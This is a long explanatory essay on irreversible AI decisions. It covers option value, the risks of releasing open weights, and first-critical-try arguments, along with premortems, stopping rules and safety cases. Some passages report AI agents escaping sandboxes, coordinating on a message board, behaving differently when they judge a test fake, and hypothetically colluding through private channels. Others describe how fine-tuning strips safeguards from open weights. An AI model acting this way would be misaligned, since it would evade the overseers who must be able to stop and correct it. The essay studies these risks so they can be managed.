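Incident reports and reviews can help a company act differently next time, but they help much less when the harm comes from an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. Before such a step, a company has to choose between acting on what it knows and waiting to learn more. The delay rule used earlier for product updates left out the value of what the company could learn by waiting. When a decision is irreversible, that value can determine whether the company should wait.

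In the 1970s, economists worked out how to account for the value of waiting before a decision that cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered choices such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is permanent, while leaving the land alone keeps both choices open. If the benefits are uncertain and better information is coming, an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits undervalues leaving the land alone. Arrow and Fisher called the value it leaves out quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, reached a similar result.

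### Publishing now or in a year

Suppose a company can publish a model's weights now or in a year. Publishing now brings benefits of 4 in the first year. After that, it brings another 10 if the model is safe, which has a probability of 80 per cent, or a loss of 30 if the model turns out to be dangerous. The expected value of publishing now is

4 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = 6

Publishing now is worth 6 and never publishing is worth 0, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend publishing. But suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is safe. The company would give up the first year's benefit of 4 and publish only if the model is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. Waiting is therefore better than publishing now by 2.

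If the company waits and learns nothing, it will still publish, because the expected gain is positive. Waiting without learning is therefore worth 8 − 6, or 2. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which here is 8 − 2, or 6.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this value can't be negative. Intuitively, someone who receives information can always ignore it. The value also doesn't depend on disliking risk, since the calculation above treats a loss of 30 as three times as bad as a gain of 10 is good.

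Some economists use the same name for a different number. OECD's *Quasi-option value* compares waiting with the best immediate choice, which gives 8 − 6, or 2. The Dixit-Pindyck option value, a related measure from the study of business investment, is also 2 here. Traeger shows that this measure differs from the value Arrow and Fisher described, though Fisher had thought the two were equivalent. Anyone who cites an "option value" to defend a delay should state which value they subtracted from which.

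### How much the company has to learn

Waiting is only worthwhile if the company is likely to learn something. If *s* is the probability that it learns the answer within the year, waiting is worth

8*s* + 2(1 − *s*) = 2 + 6*s*

Waiting is worth more than 6 only if *s*, the chance of learning the answer, is above two-thirds. If the chance is even, waiting is worth 5, and the company should publish now. That would have been the right decision even if the model later proved dangerous.

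Few tests give a certain answer. The test in an earlier example flagged 80 per cent of faulty updates and 10 per cent of sound ones. If the company waited for a test that good and published only a model that passed, the result would be

(0.8 × 0.9 × 10) − (0.2 × 0.2 × 30) = 6

which is exactly what it would get by publishing now. A test that caught 95 per cent of dangerous models would raise this to 6.9.

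Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. But a company may learn some things about a model only when people use it, and withholding it for a year would not reveal them. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses a similar problem for firms that adopt AI. A firm can deploy a system fully, wait, or pay for a limited pilot to learn something before making the larger decision.

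A developer can do much the same by offering the model on its own servers for a year before deciding whether to publish the weights. Suppose this brings 2 of the first year's 4 units of benefit, and a dangerous model does 3 units of harm before the year ends. If the developer is certain to learn whether the model is dangerous, the plan is worth 2 − (0.2 × 3) + 8, or 9.4, which is more than either publishing now or waiting. It would still be better than publishing now if the chance of learning this were only 44 per cent.

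The company might learn less than that about the weights from a year of running the model on its own servers, because its safeguards stay in place throughout. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing what an open model could do after malicious fine-tuning, extra training meant to make it harmful. The company can do that privately before it publishes anything.

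### Degrees of reversibility

Now suppose the company never publishes the weights and could withdraw the model before it did any damage. Releasing it immediately would be worth 4 + 8, or 12, compared with 8 for waiting. The company should therefore release it immediately, even though the odds and the losses haven't changed.

Most decisions fall between these two cases. If withdrawing the model would avert a share *w* of the loss, and the company is as likely to learn the answer either way, waiting wins only if

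*s* × (1 − *w*) > 2/3

So if withdrawal would avert more than a third of the loss, releasing now is better even when waiting would certainly reveal the answer.

Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A more useful question is how much of an effect somebody could undo. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests asking whether the effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it, and whether they could reverse it if they tried. Five kinds of AI decision might compare as follows.

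| Decision | What the developer can undo | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a model on its own servers | Restore the old version | Harm to users in the meantime |
| Releasing a model in stages | Stop expanding access, or withdraw it | Whatever the first users did with the model |
| Publishing weights | Remove the official copy | Every copy that somebody has downloaded |
| Disclosing a dangerous method | Remove the document, or help others build a defence | What readers have learned |
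| Giving an AI system control of critical services | Return control to people, while they can still do the work | Dependence that grows with time |

The danger from disclosing a harmful method can be temporary. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw lose most of their value once people have installed the fix. There may be no comparable fix for a pathogen, so instructions for making one more dangerous could stay useful for decades.

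Handing control to an AI system may be easy to reverse at first and nearly impossible later. For example, a power company might let an AI system run its grid and stop replacing control-room staff who leave. If a fifth of those remaining leave each year, about a third of the original staff are left after five years, and they may be out of practice. Reviewers might find that nobody ever decided to make the change permanent. The company could preserve its ability to take back control by holding regular drills in which people run the grid without the system.

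### What a developer loses when it publishes weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models. Z.AI has a commercial reason to play down the risks, so its agreement makes the point somewhat more credible.

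According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor use, limit requests, investigate abuse, cut off users, update the safeguards and shut the model down. It can do none of this to a copy that somebody else has downloaded. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, remove its safeguards, give it tools and pass it on without the developer knowing.

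According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers also can't make people install a corrected version, so a flaw can persist in products that other companies have built on the model. Tse and colleagues add that developers can't observe misuse or trace it to its source. They may therefore never hear of many incidents, and so can't review them.

Safeguards trained into the weights offer limited protection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that training on a few dozen examples can remove them within minutes. Even retraining a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards by accident. The largest models still take expensive hardware and a lot of expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. That barrier may not last, since computing tends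 to get cheaper while the weights stay public.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness. Researchers have removed safeguards from Llama 2, an open model, and also from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one, using the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. Closed models can therefore be misused too, but the misuse is easier to stop. OpenAI could close its fine-tuning service or screen what customers submit, while nobody could control how every copy of Llama 2 is fine-tuned.

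Open weights also have benefits that a hosted model can't fully match. Researchers can study a model's internal workings and check its developer's claims. Organisations can use it without sending private data elsewhere, and people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Some of these benefits make AI safer, so they should count towards the 4 and the 10 in the example. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes keeping open release for less capable systems and banning it for the most capable tier. Tse and colleagues would instead have precautions start at a lower level of dangerous capability when a developer plans to publish the weights. Their approach fits the example better, because the right choice depends on how much harm the model could do, not only on whether it is open. However, a ban would be easier to enforce.

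### What delay can cost

The strongest objection to waiting is that delay can also do permanent damage. If a model would help doctors treat patients, those who die during the year of waiting will never benefit from it. We can account for this in the example by raising the value of the first year's benefits from 4. If it were more than 6, publishing now would be the better choice even if waiting were certain to reveal the answer.

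A company can also wait for nothing if a rival publishes a similar model. Counting everyone's gains and losses, suppose there is a probability *r* that a rival does so at the end of the year without checking whether the model is safe. In that case the first company's tests protect nobody, and the result is worth 2 instead of 8. Waiting is then worth

8(1 − *r*) + 2*r* = 8 − 6*r*

which is more than 6 only if *r* is below a third. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that advanced open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, so for many models *r* could easily be higher than that. This is close to Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge to pause. It is weaker if the first company's release would encourage the rival's.

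Sometimes similar models are already public. OpenAI examined the biological risks of gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would probably have kept little of this knowledge from anyone. But if every developer reasons this way, releases that each add little to what is already public may together add a great deal.

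Gollier and Treich (2003) argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. A developer that waits loses sales, while much of the benefit goes to other people. This is a reason for governments or groups of companies, rather than individual companies, to set the waiting period.

Precautions can be irreversible as well. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies this problem for climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to emit less until scientists know more about the damage. But money spent on pollution controls can't be recovered, which is a reason to build fewer of them until then. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that these two effects work in opposite directions. When some of the cost is unrecoverable, Kolstad's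 models give no general answer about whether uncertainty should raise or lower emissions at first.

The same is true of expensive safeguards for AI. Suppose a company is considering a secure facility that costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 30, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening. Building it now is worth 0.2 × 30 − 5, or 1. If the company will know in a year whether the danger is real, and no harm can happen before then, waiting is worth 0.2 × (30 − 5), or 5. But if four-fifths of the harm would come in the first year, a facility built later would prevent a loss of only 6. Waiting would then be worth 0.2 × (6 − 5), or 0.2, which is less than 1, so the company should build now.

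Postponing a safeguard therefore doesn't always mean missing a safety opportunity. But this argument only justifies waiting when a company couldn't recover the money it would spend on the safeguard. It would not have justified running the hacking tests in July 2026 without OpenAI's monitors, because OpenAI already had them and could have stopped paying for the extra computing power at any time.

### When the choice is how much

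Publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) confirms that the 1974 result holds for such choices. The result is less certain to hold when people decide how much of something to do, such as how many power stations to hand over to an AI system this year.

Epstein gave a general condition for these cases in 1980. People who expect to learn will end up either more or less worried than they are now. They should do less today if that prospect raises the expected future loss from doing a little more today, and do more if it lowers that loss.

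*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applied this to a product that may prove toxic, where the harm depends on how much people have used in total. It compared two societies that face the same risk, where only one expects scientists to learn more about it. The society that expects to learn more can cut back later if the news is bad, which is a reason to use more now. But it will use a lot if the news is good, so it also expects to take on more risk later, which is a reason to be careful now.

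In their model, the second reason outweighs the first only if people's "prudence", which makes them save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. If *v* is the value people place on consumption, risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. In a standard model where people consume an amount *x*, these equal γ/*x* and (γ + 1)/*x*, where γ measures how strongly they dislike risk relative to what they have. The condition is then γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ must be below 1. Economists often assume that γ is above 1, in which case the prospect of learning justifies using more of the product now.

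Narain and colleagues reply that a failure of this condition does not prove that learning favours less caution. They think real exceptions are rare and probably unimportant in practice, although Fisher, one of the group, was defending his own result. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* accepts that the result fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. These exceptions matter little for a single decision to publish weights, but they are a reason to doubt a general rule that uncertainty always calls for a slower rollout.

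### Judging a missed chance to wait

A missed chance to wait is more serious when the company could not have reversed the step. In the example, a company that was certain to learn the answer within a year lost 2 by publishing the weights at once. A company that could have withdrawn the model before any damage would have gained 4 by releasing it at once. The two companies could have had the same test results and been equally impatient, but only the one that published the weights made a mistake.

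OpenAI could replace its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which flattered users, with the previous version in about 24 hours because the model ran on its own servers. If OpenAI had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept flattering people until its owner replaced it, and OpenAI could not have known how many were still in use. The testers' vague unease about the update would then have been a stronger reason to wait.

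A reviewer judging a decision not to wait needs to know what information was coming, when it was due, and whether it could have changed the decision. A developer that published a model's weights two weeks before an outside tester's report was due would need a strong reason for not waiting. A developer with no tests planned would have had less to gain from waiting, but would still need to explain why it had planned none.

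Reviewers should also be careful about recommending delay for its own sake. In the example, a company that paused for a year without running any tests would end up with 2 instead of 6 and would still publish the same model. A reviewer who thinks the company should have waited should therefore be able to name the test it should have run.

A developer may make the same kind of irreversible decision many times, such as publishing the weights of successive models, and improve its checks each time. Before each release, it can record how it would undo the release, how long that would take, and what effects would remain. If it could undo almost nothing, it has good reason to ask for stronger evidence before going ahead.

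## One-shot decisions and processes that can be repeated

A one-shot decision happens only once, so there are no earlier trials of the same kind to learn from, as there are when a company publishes the weights of successive models. Whether a company can repeat a decision is separate from whether it can undo it.

| | The company can undo it | The company cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| It happens many times | Updating an assistant on the company's own servers | Publishing the weights of successive models |
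| It happens once | Moving a bank's fraud checks to an AI system while keeping the old system ready | Building the first AI system that could take control from people and keep it |

Trial and error suits the assistant, because each mistake does little harm and helps with the next update. The bank switches only once, but it can switch back after a bad week. A company that publishes weights can't undo a bad release, though it can correct its procedure for later ones. Somebody who builds a system that takes control permanently can't undo the mistake or correct the procedure for next time, and researchers disagree about whether AI developers will ever face that decision.

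### What a clean record shows

Suppose a company has made *n* releases without a serious failure, and each had the same independent chance *p* of one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper limit for *p*, because any higher failure rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in 20. For large *n*, the limit is about

3 / *n*

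so 300 clean releases put the failure rate below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

A 1 per cent risk of failure adds up if a company takes it often. Over 100 releases, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. A company with 300 clean releases still can't rule out a 1 per cent risk per release, so a failure in the next 100 could be more likely than not.

To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials without an incident. Developers can run that many tests, although nobody will release that many frontier models. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for its July report and found three incidents, which involved six runs. If it had searched only a random tenth of the test runs, it would have had about an even chance of missing all three incidents.

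The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are alike. A new model with more tools may have a different failure rate, in which case the old record is little help in estimating it.

### Why repeating a bad bet does not improve it

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his lunch companions a bet on a coin toss. They would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused, because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Over 100 tosses he could expect to win $5,000, and his chance of losing money overall would be less than one in 2,000.

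Samuelson proved that these answers conflict if the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had already won or lost. After 99 tosses, he would refuse the last one because it is a single bet. Knowing this, he would treat the 99th toss as a single bet and refuse it too, and so on back to the first. Playing 100 times makes an overall loss much less likely, but raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000.

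The condition is strict, because somebody who refuses one bet when they need the $100 for rent might happily continue after winning a few. Samuelson's bet was favourable on average, but a risky release may not be. Suppose a release gains 1 unit and has a 1 per cent chance of losing 300. It loses 2 units on average, so 100 releases lose an average of 200. A company that made all 100 would still have a 37 per cent chance of having no failures, and in that case its managers would probably think their decisions had been right.

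Repetition helps if the company learns between releases. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent and the company learns enough from each release to cut the remaining risk by a twentieth. The chance of at least one failure in 100 releases is then 18 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the risk stays at 1 per cent. A company facing a one-shot decision has to make those improvements beforehand, using other evidence.

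### The argument that AI must be safe at the first critical try

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to manage epidemics and industrial accidents through long experience. Bostrom argues that they can't manage existential risks this way, because nobody would be left in a position to learn from the mistake. He gives an early example, the first atomic test, which some people worried would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a risk because people had to decide using what they knew at the time.

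The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long made a similar argument about advanced AI, and restates it in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026). ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people. The argument has roughly five steps.

1. Somebody will eventually build an AI system, or a group of systems, that could overpower humanity.
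2. If it did so, people could not recover and try again.
3. Developers can safely experiment only on systems that could not do this, and those systems differ in ways that matter.
4. Developers therefore can't use trial and error to find the faults that appear only in the more powerful system. What they learned from weaker systems has to be enough.
5. Their understanding of AI is too poor for that to be likely.

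Most of the disagreement is about the third and fifth steps. A more capable system may have faults that never arise in a weaker one. A weaker system may also behave well because it can tell that a rebellion would fail, so its behavior is little evidence of what it would do if it could succeed. Yudkowsky compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

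He also uses two spacecraft to show that careful testing can miss a fatal fault. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked and built up during its 11 months in space, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and could test equipment on the ground, but those tests did not reproduce the whole journey.

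The other spacecraft, Viking 1, could receive software updates on Mars, so engineers could fix some faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction. AI developers should take this case seriously because they also rely on being able to stop or retrain a system that goes wrong, and a fault could remove that ability.

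But the examples don't show how likely failure is. Viking 1 landed safely in 1976, on NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and worked for six years. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observes that wars are also one-shot for both sides, yet one side often wins. Another asks whether an AI system would find its first attempt to take over just as hard. It might, but defeating one attempt would not necessarily prevent the next.

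### Whether weaker systems give enough warning

Christiano (2022), an AI researcher, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn a lot beforehand by creating small examples of alignment failures and studying deception in systems that aren't yet dangerous. He expects developers to keep training systems as their abilities gradually increase, so there need not be a drastic jump from weak systems to strong ones. In his view, AI systems should also be able to speed up safety research before they become catastrophically dangerous.

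Yudkowsky agrees that developers learn something from experiments on weaker systems, but doubts that they learn enough. As another commenter on his post points out, the disagreement is about how much of that knowledge will still apply to a much stronger system.

Suppose a powerful system could have 20 independent faults, any of which would be fatal. If developers have a 95 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one in weaker systems, they have a 36 per cent chance of fixing them all. At 99 per cent, this rises to 82 per cent. But if four of the faults appear only in the powerful system, and developers have a 50 per cent chance of avoiding each through good design, their overall chance falls to about 5 per cent, even with a 99 per cent chance of fixing each of the others. Christiano could reply that few faults would be fatal or that few would appear so late, but nobody has good figures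 for either.

Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not so much harder for scientists.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) asks whether people could avoid the critical try. He suggests trying to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI system could take over. That may mean relying on other AI systems for defence, which is dangerous if those systems can cooperate with the attacker. Developers could reduce this danger by denying AI systems private ways to communicate. Carlsmith thinks this would be difficult with highly superintelligent systems, and blocking communication would not stop many systems from seeking power separately at about the same time.

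The incidents of 2026 give each side some evidence. OpenAI's agents escaped, cooperated and wrote openly about their plans while people could still switch them off. Their message board was an early, limited case of the coordination that worries Carlsmith. OpenAI discovered it before any agents could do permanent, large-scale damage, so it was also the sort of warning Christiano expected from weaker systems.

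OpenAI did not make good use of the warnings in May and June, and its repairs in July lasted less than two days, so Christiano's worry about institutions looks well founded. Anthropic's experiments also support the claim that safe tests can differ from reality in ways that matter, because in every simulated run where its models did severe harm, they had recognised at least part of the situation as fake.

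Those models may have behaved worse because they thought nothing was real. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about the opposite problem, a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to win. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic did not clearly involve such a model, but that is weak evidence that it won't happen, because a model that was waiting successfully would not have caused an incident. The events of 2026 are evidence that there will be warning signs before dangerous systems arrive, and that companies will fail to act on them.

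### Learning from one case or none

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations can learn about events that have rarely or never happened. They can study near-histories, which are events that almost happened, or construct hypothetical histories, which are events that could have happened if a few conditions had been different. An organisation that does this treats its actual past as only one of several possible results of the same decisions.

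A near-history can usually be interpreted in more than one way. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the airline has evidence that collisions are a danger and also that its pilots can avoid them. People may settle on the second, more comfortable reading, especially if they are prone to near-miss bias. March and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not guarantee valid knowledge or even agreement about what an event meant.

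A company can make a hypothetical history more precise by breaking the disaster into steps that it can observe separately. Suppose agents escape their sandbox in 2 per cent of runs, monitors miss 10 per cent of the escapes that testers stage, and staff are too slow to stop 5 per cent of practice attacks. If these steps are independent, an escape goes unnoticed and staff are then too slow in

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001

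or one run in 10,000. The company has estimated a risk that it would otherwise need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out. The US nuclear regulator has used a more elaborate version of this method since 1979 to judge how close minor events at power stations came to damaging a reactor core.

The steps may not be independent. An agent clever enough to fool the monitor might also slow down the staff. If staff are too slow half the time when the monitor has missed an escape, the risk is ten times higher. Multiplying the steps' probabilities also leaves out any route to disaster that nobody thought of, which is the hardest problem with a truly new system.

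### Premortems

A premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, is a simple way to produce hypothetical histories. Before work begins, the leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has failed badly, and everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons why. The leader then asks each person in turn for one reason, repeating this until the lists run out, and the team changes the plan to deal with the most serious ones. Since everyone has to explain the failure, nobody looks disloyal for raising a doubt.

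OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. A premortem before the restart could have helped if it had included people from the team that saw the message board in May, or the responders who found it in June, because any of them could have told the leaders about it.

A 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when they treated the outcome as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. Klein cited the study for his claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but the study did not test whether the reasons were correct.

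In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Holding a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than using other methods, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but the study doesn't show that premortems prevent failures. They are probably still worth holding before a major decision, since an hour of ten people's time costs much less than a training run.

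The team also has to act on what it finds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post says at least two people wrote classified reports, years before the Chernobyl explosion, describing how a reactor of that type could explode. According to the commenter, the authorities thought the fix too expensive and relied on a written rule against running the reactor in the condition that made an explosion possible. But the control room did not display the number operators needed to follow the rule.

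### Rehearsals

Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a complicated task that people got right the first time because they had learned enough from lower-stakes attempts. In May 1969, two months before the landing, the Apollo 10 crew flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back. They rehearsed nearly everything except the final descent, so NASA knew which part remained untested.

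An AI developer could likewise rehearse a large training run with a smaller model, the real monitoring system and the staff who will be on duty. Testers could stage an escape at night and time how long staff take to stop the run. They could also disable the stop system to see whether staff can stop the run another way, which would test for the problem that ended the Viking mission.

But a model, unlike the moon in NASA's rehearsal, may behave differently because the developer is rehearsing. A rehearsal is therefore better evidence about staff and equipment than about how a more capable model would behave. The developer should list the remaining differences between the rehearsal and the real run, and decide whether it can justify going ahead despite each one.

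### Stopping rules set in advance

A stopping rule specifies what result would halt the work, who would halt it, and what has to happen before it restarts. A team should write the rule before the work begins, because halting is harder to accept after they have spent money and announced a date. Clinical trials often have such rules, with an independent committee that watches for signs of harm.

AI companies' safety frameworks, or frontier safety policies, are the nearest equivalent to stopping rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies typically plan evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. The policies are most useful for this purpose if they specify which evaluation result requires a halt. When OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, its largest planned training run was already on hold, so it knew what it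 would lose by waiting.

Choosing the threshold for stopping a training run takes some arithmetic. Suppose agents try to break out in one task per 1,000 in a sound run and one per 100 in a faulty one. If the company checks tasks in batches of 1,000 and stops the run when a batch contains four or more attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of catching a faulty run in the first batch, and only a 2 per cent chance per batch of stopping a sound one. Over 50 batches, though, the chance of stopping a sound run at least once rises to 62 per cent, and staff might start ignoring the rule. Raising the threshold to six attempts cuts that chance to 3 per cent, and the company would still catch 93 per cent of faulty runs in the first batch.

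A count like this makes sense only if the company can recover from the attempts it counts. If one successful escape could do permanent damage, the rule has to depend on an earlier warning sign, such as a failed rehearsal or a monitor that misses too many staged escapes.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how developers could apply the idea to frontier AI, drawing on its history in safety-critical industries. Britain, for example, began requiring offshore operators to write safety cases after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988.

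The same approach could work for a training run, before anyone deploys the model. The main claim might be that no agent will do serious harm outside the company during the run. Three smaller claims could support it: agents can't reach the internet, monitors will catch any that do within five minutes, and staff can stop the run within another minute. The company would list the assumptions behind each claim and the evidence for it, such as results from staged escapes. A critic could then show exactly where the argument fails, for example if the testers staged only the kinds of escape they already knew about.

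This suits a one-shot decision better than a list of past successes does, because the company has to explain why its evidence applies to a new situation. It also reverses the burden of proof that engineers faced before both shuttle disasters.

A safety case can also become a defense of a decision that people have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years. An AI company could reduce this risk by paying a separate team to look for flaws in the safety case and giving somebody outside the project the power to reject it.

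### Which lessons of ordinary reviews carry over

Much of what makes an ordinary review fair also applies to a one-shot decision. Reviewers still need a record of what people know, which alternatives they have considered and who disagrees. They can trace how budgets and deadlines are affecting the decision, and ask who has the authority to stop. But they have to do this beforehand, while the answers can still change the decision. Outside investigators would also have to read the staff's messages and question the managers before the run begins.

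Companies can also fully review the smaller events that lead up to the decision. After a rehearsal in which a staged escape went unnoticed, they could use CAST to find out why, as thoroughly as if the escape had been real. Recommendations that rely on equipment or authority are especially valuable here, because staff can't get better at the task by repeating it.

Methods that depend on seeing results work poorly for one-shot decisions. A company can't compare its forecasts with the outcomes of many similar decisions, or audit a random sample of them. It can't wait for an incident to reveal a weak safeguard and then fix it. Regret comes too late to improve the decision, although anticipated regret might lead somebody to prepare more carefully. Waiting can still have quasi-option value, but only if useful evidence can arrive before the decision.

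A single success is also weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. By the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule, one trial without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. If a company takes a gamble of this kind and it succeeds, a reviewer should still ask whether the company had good reason to expect success.
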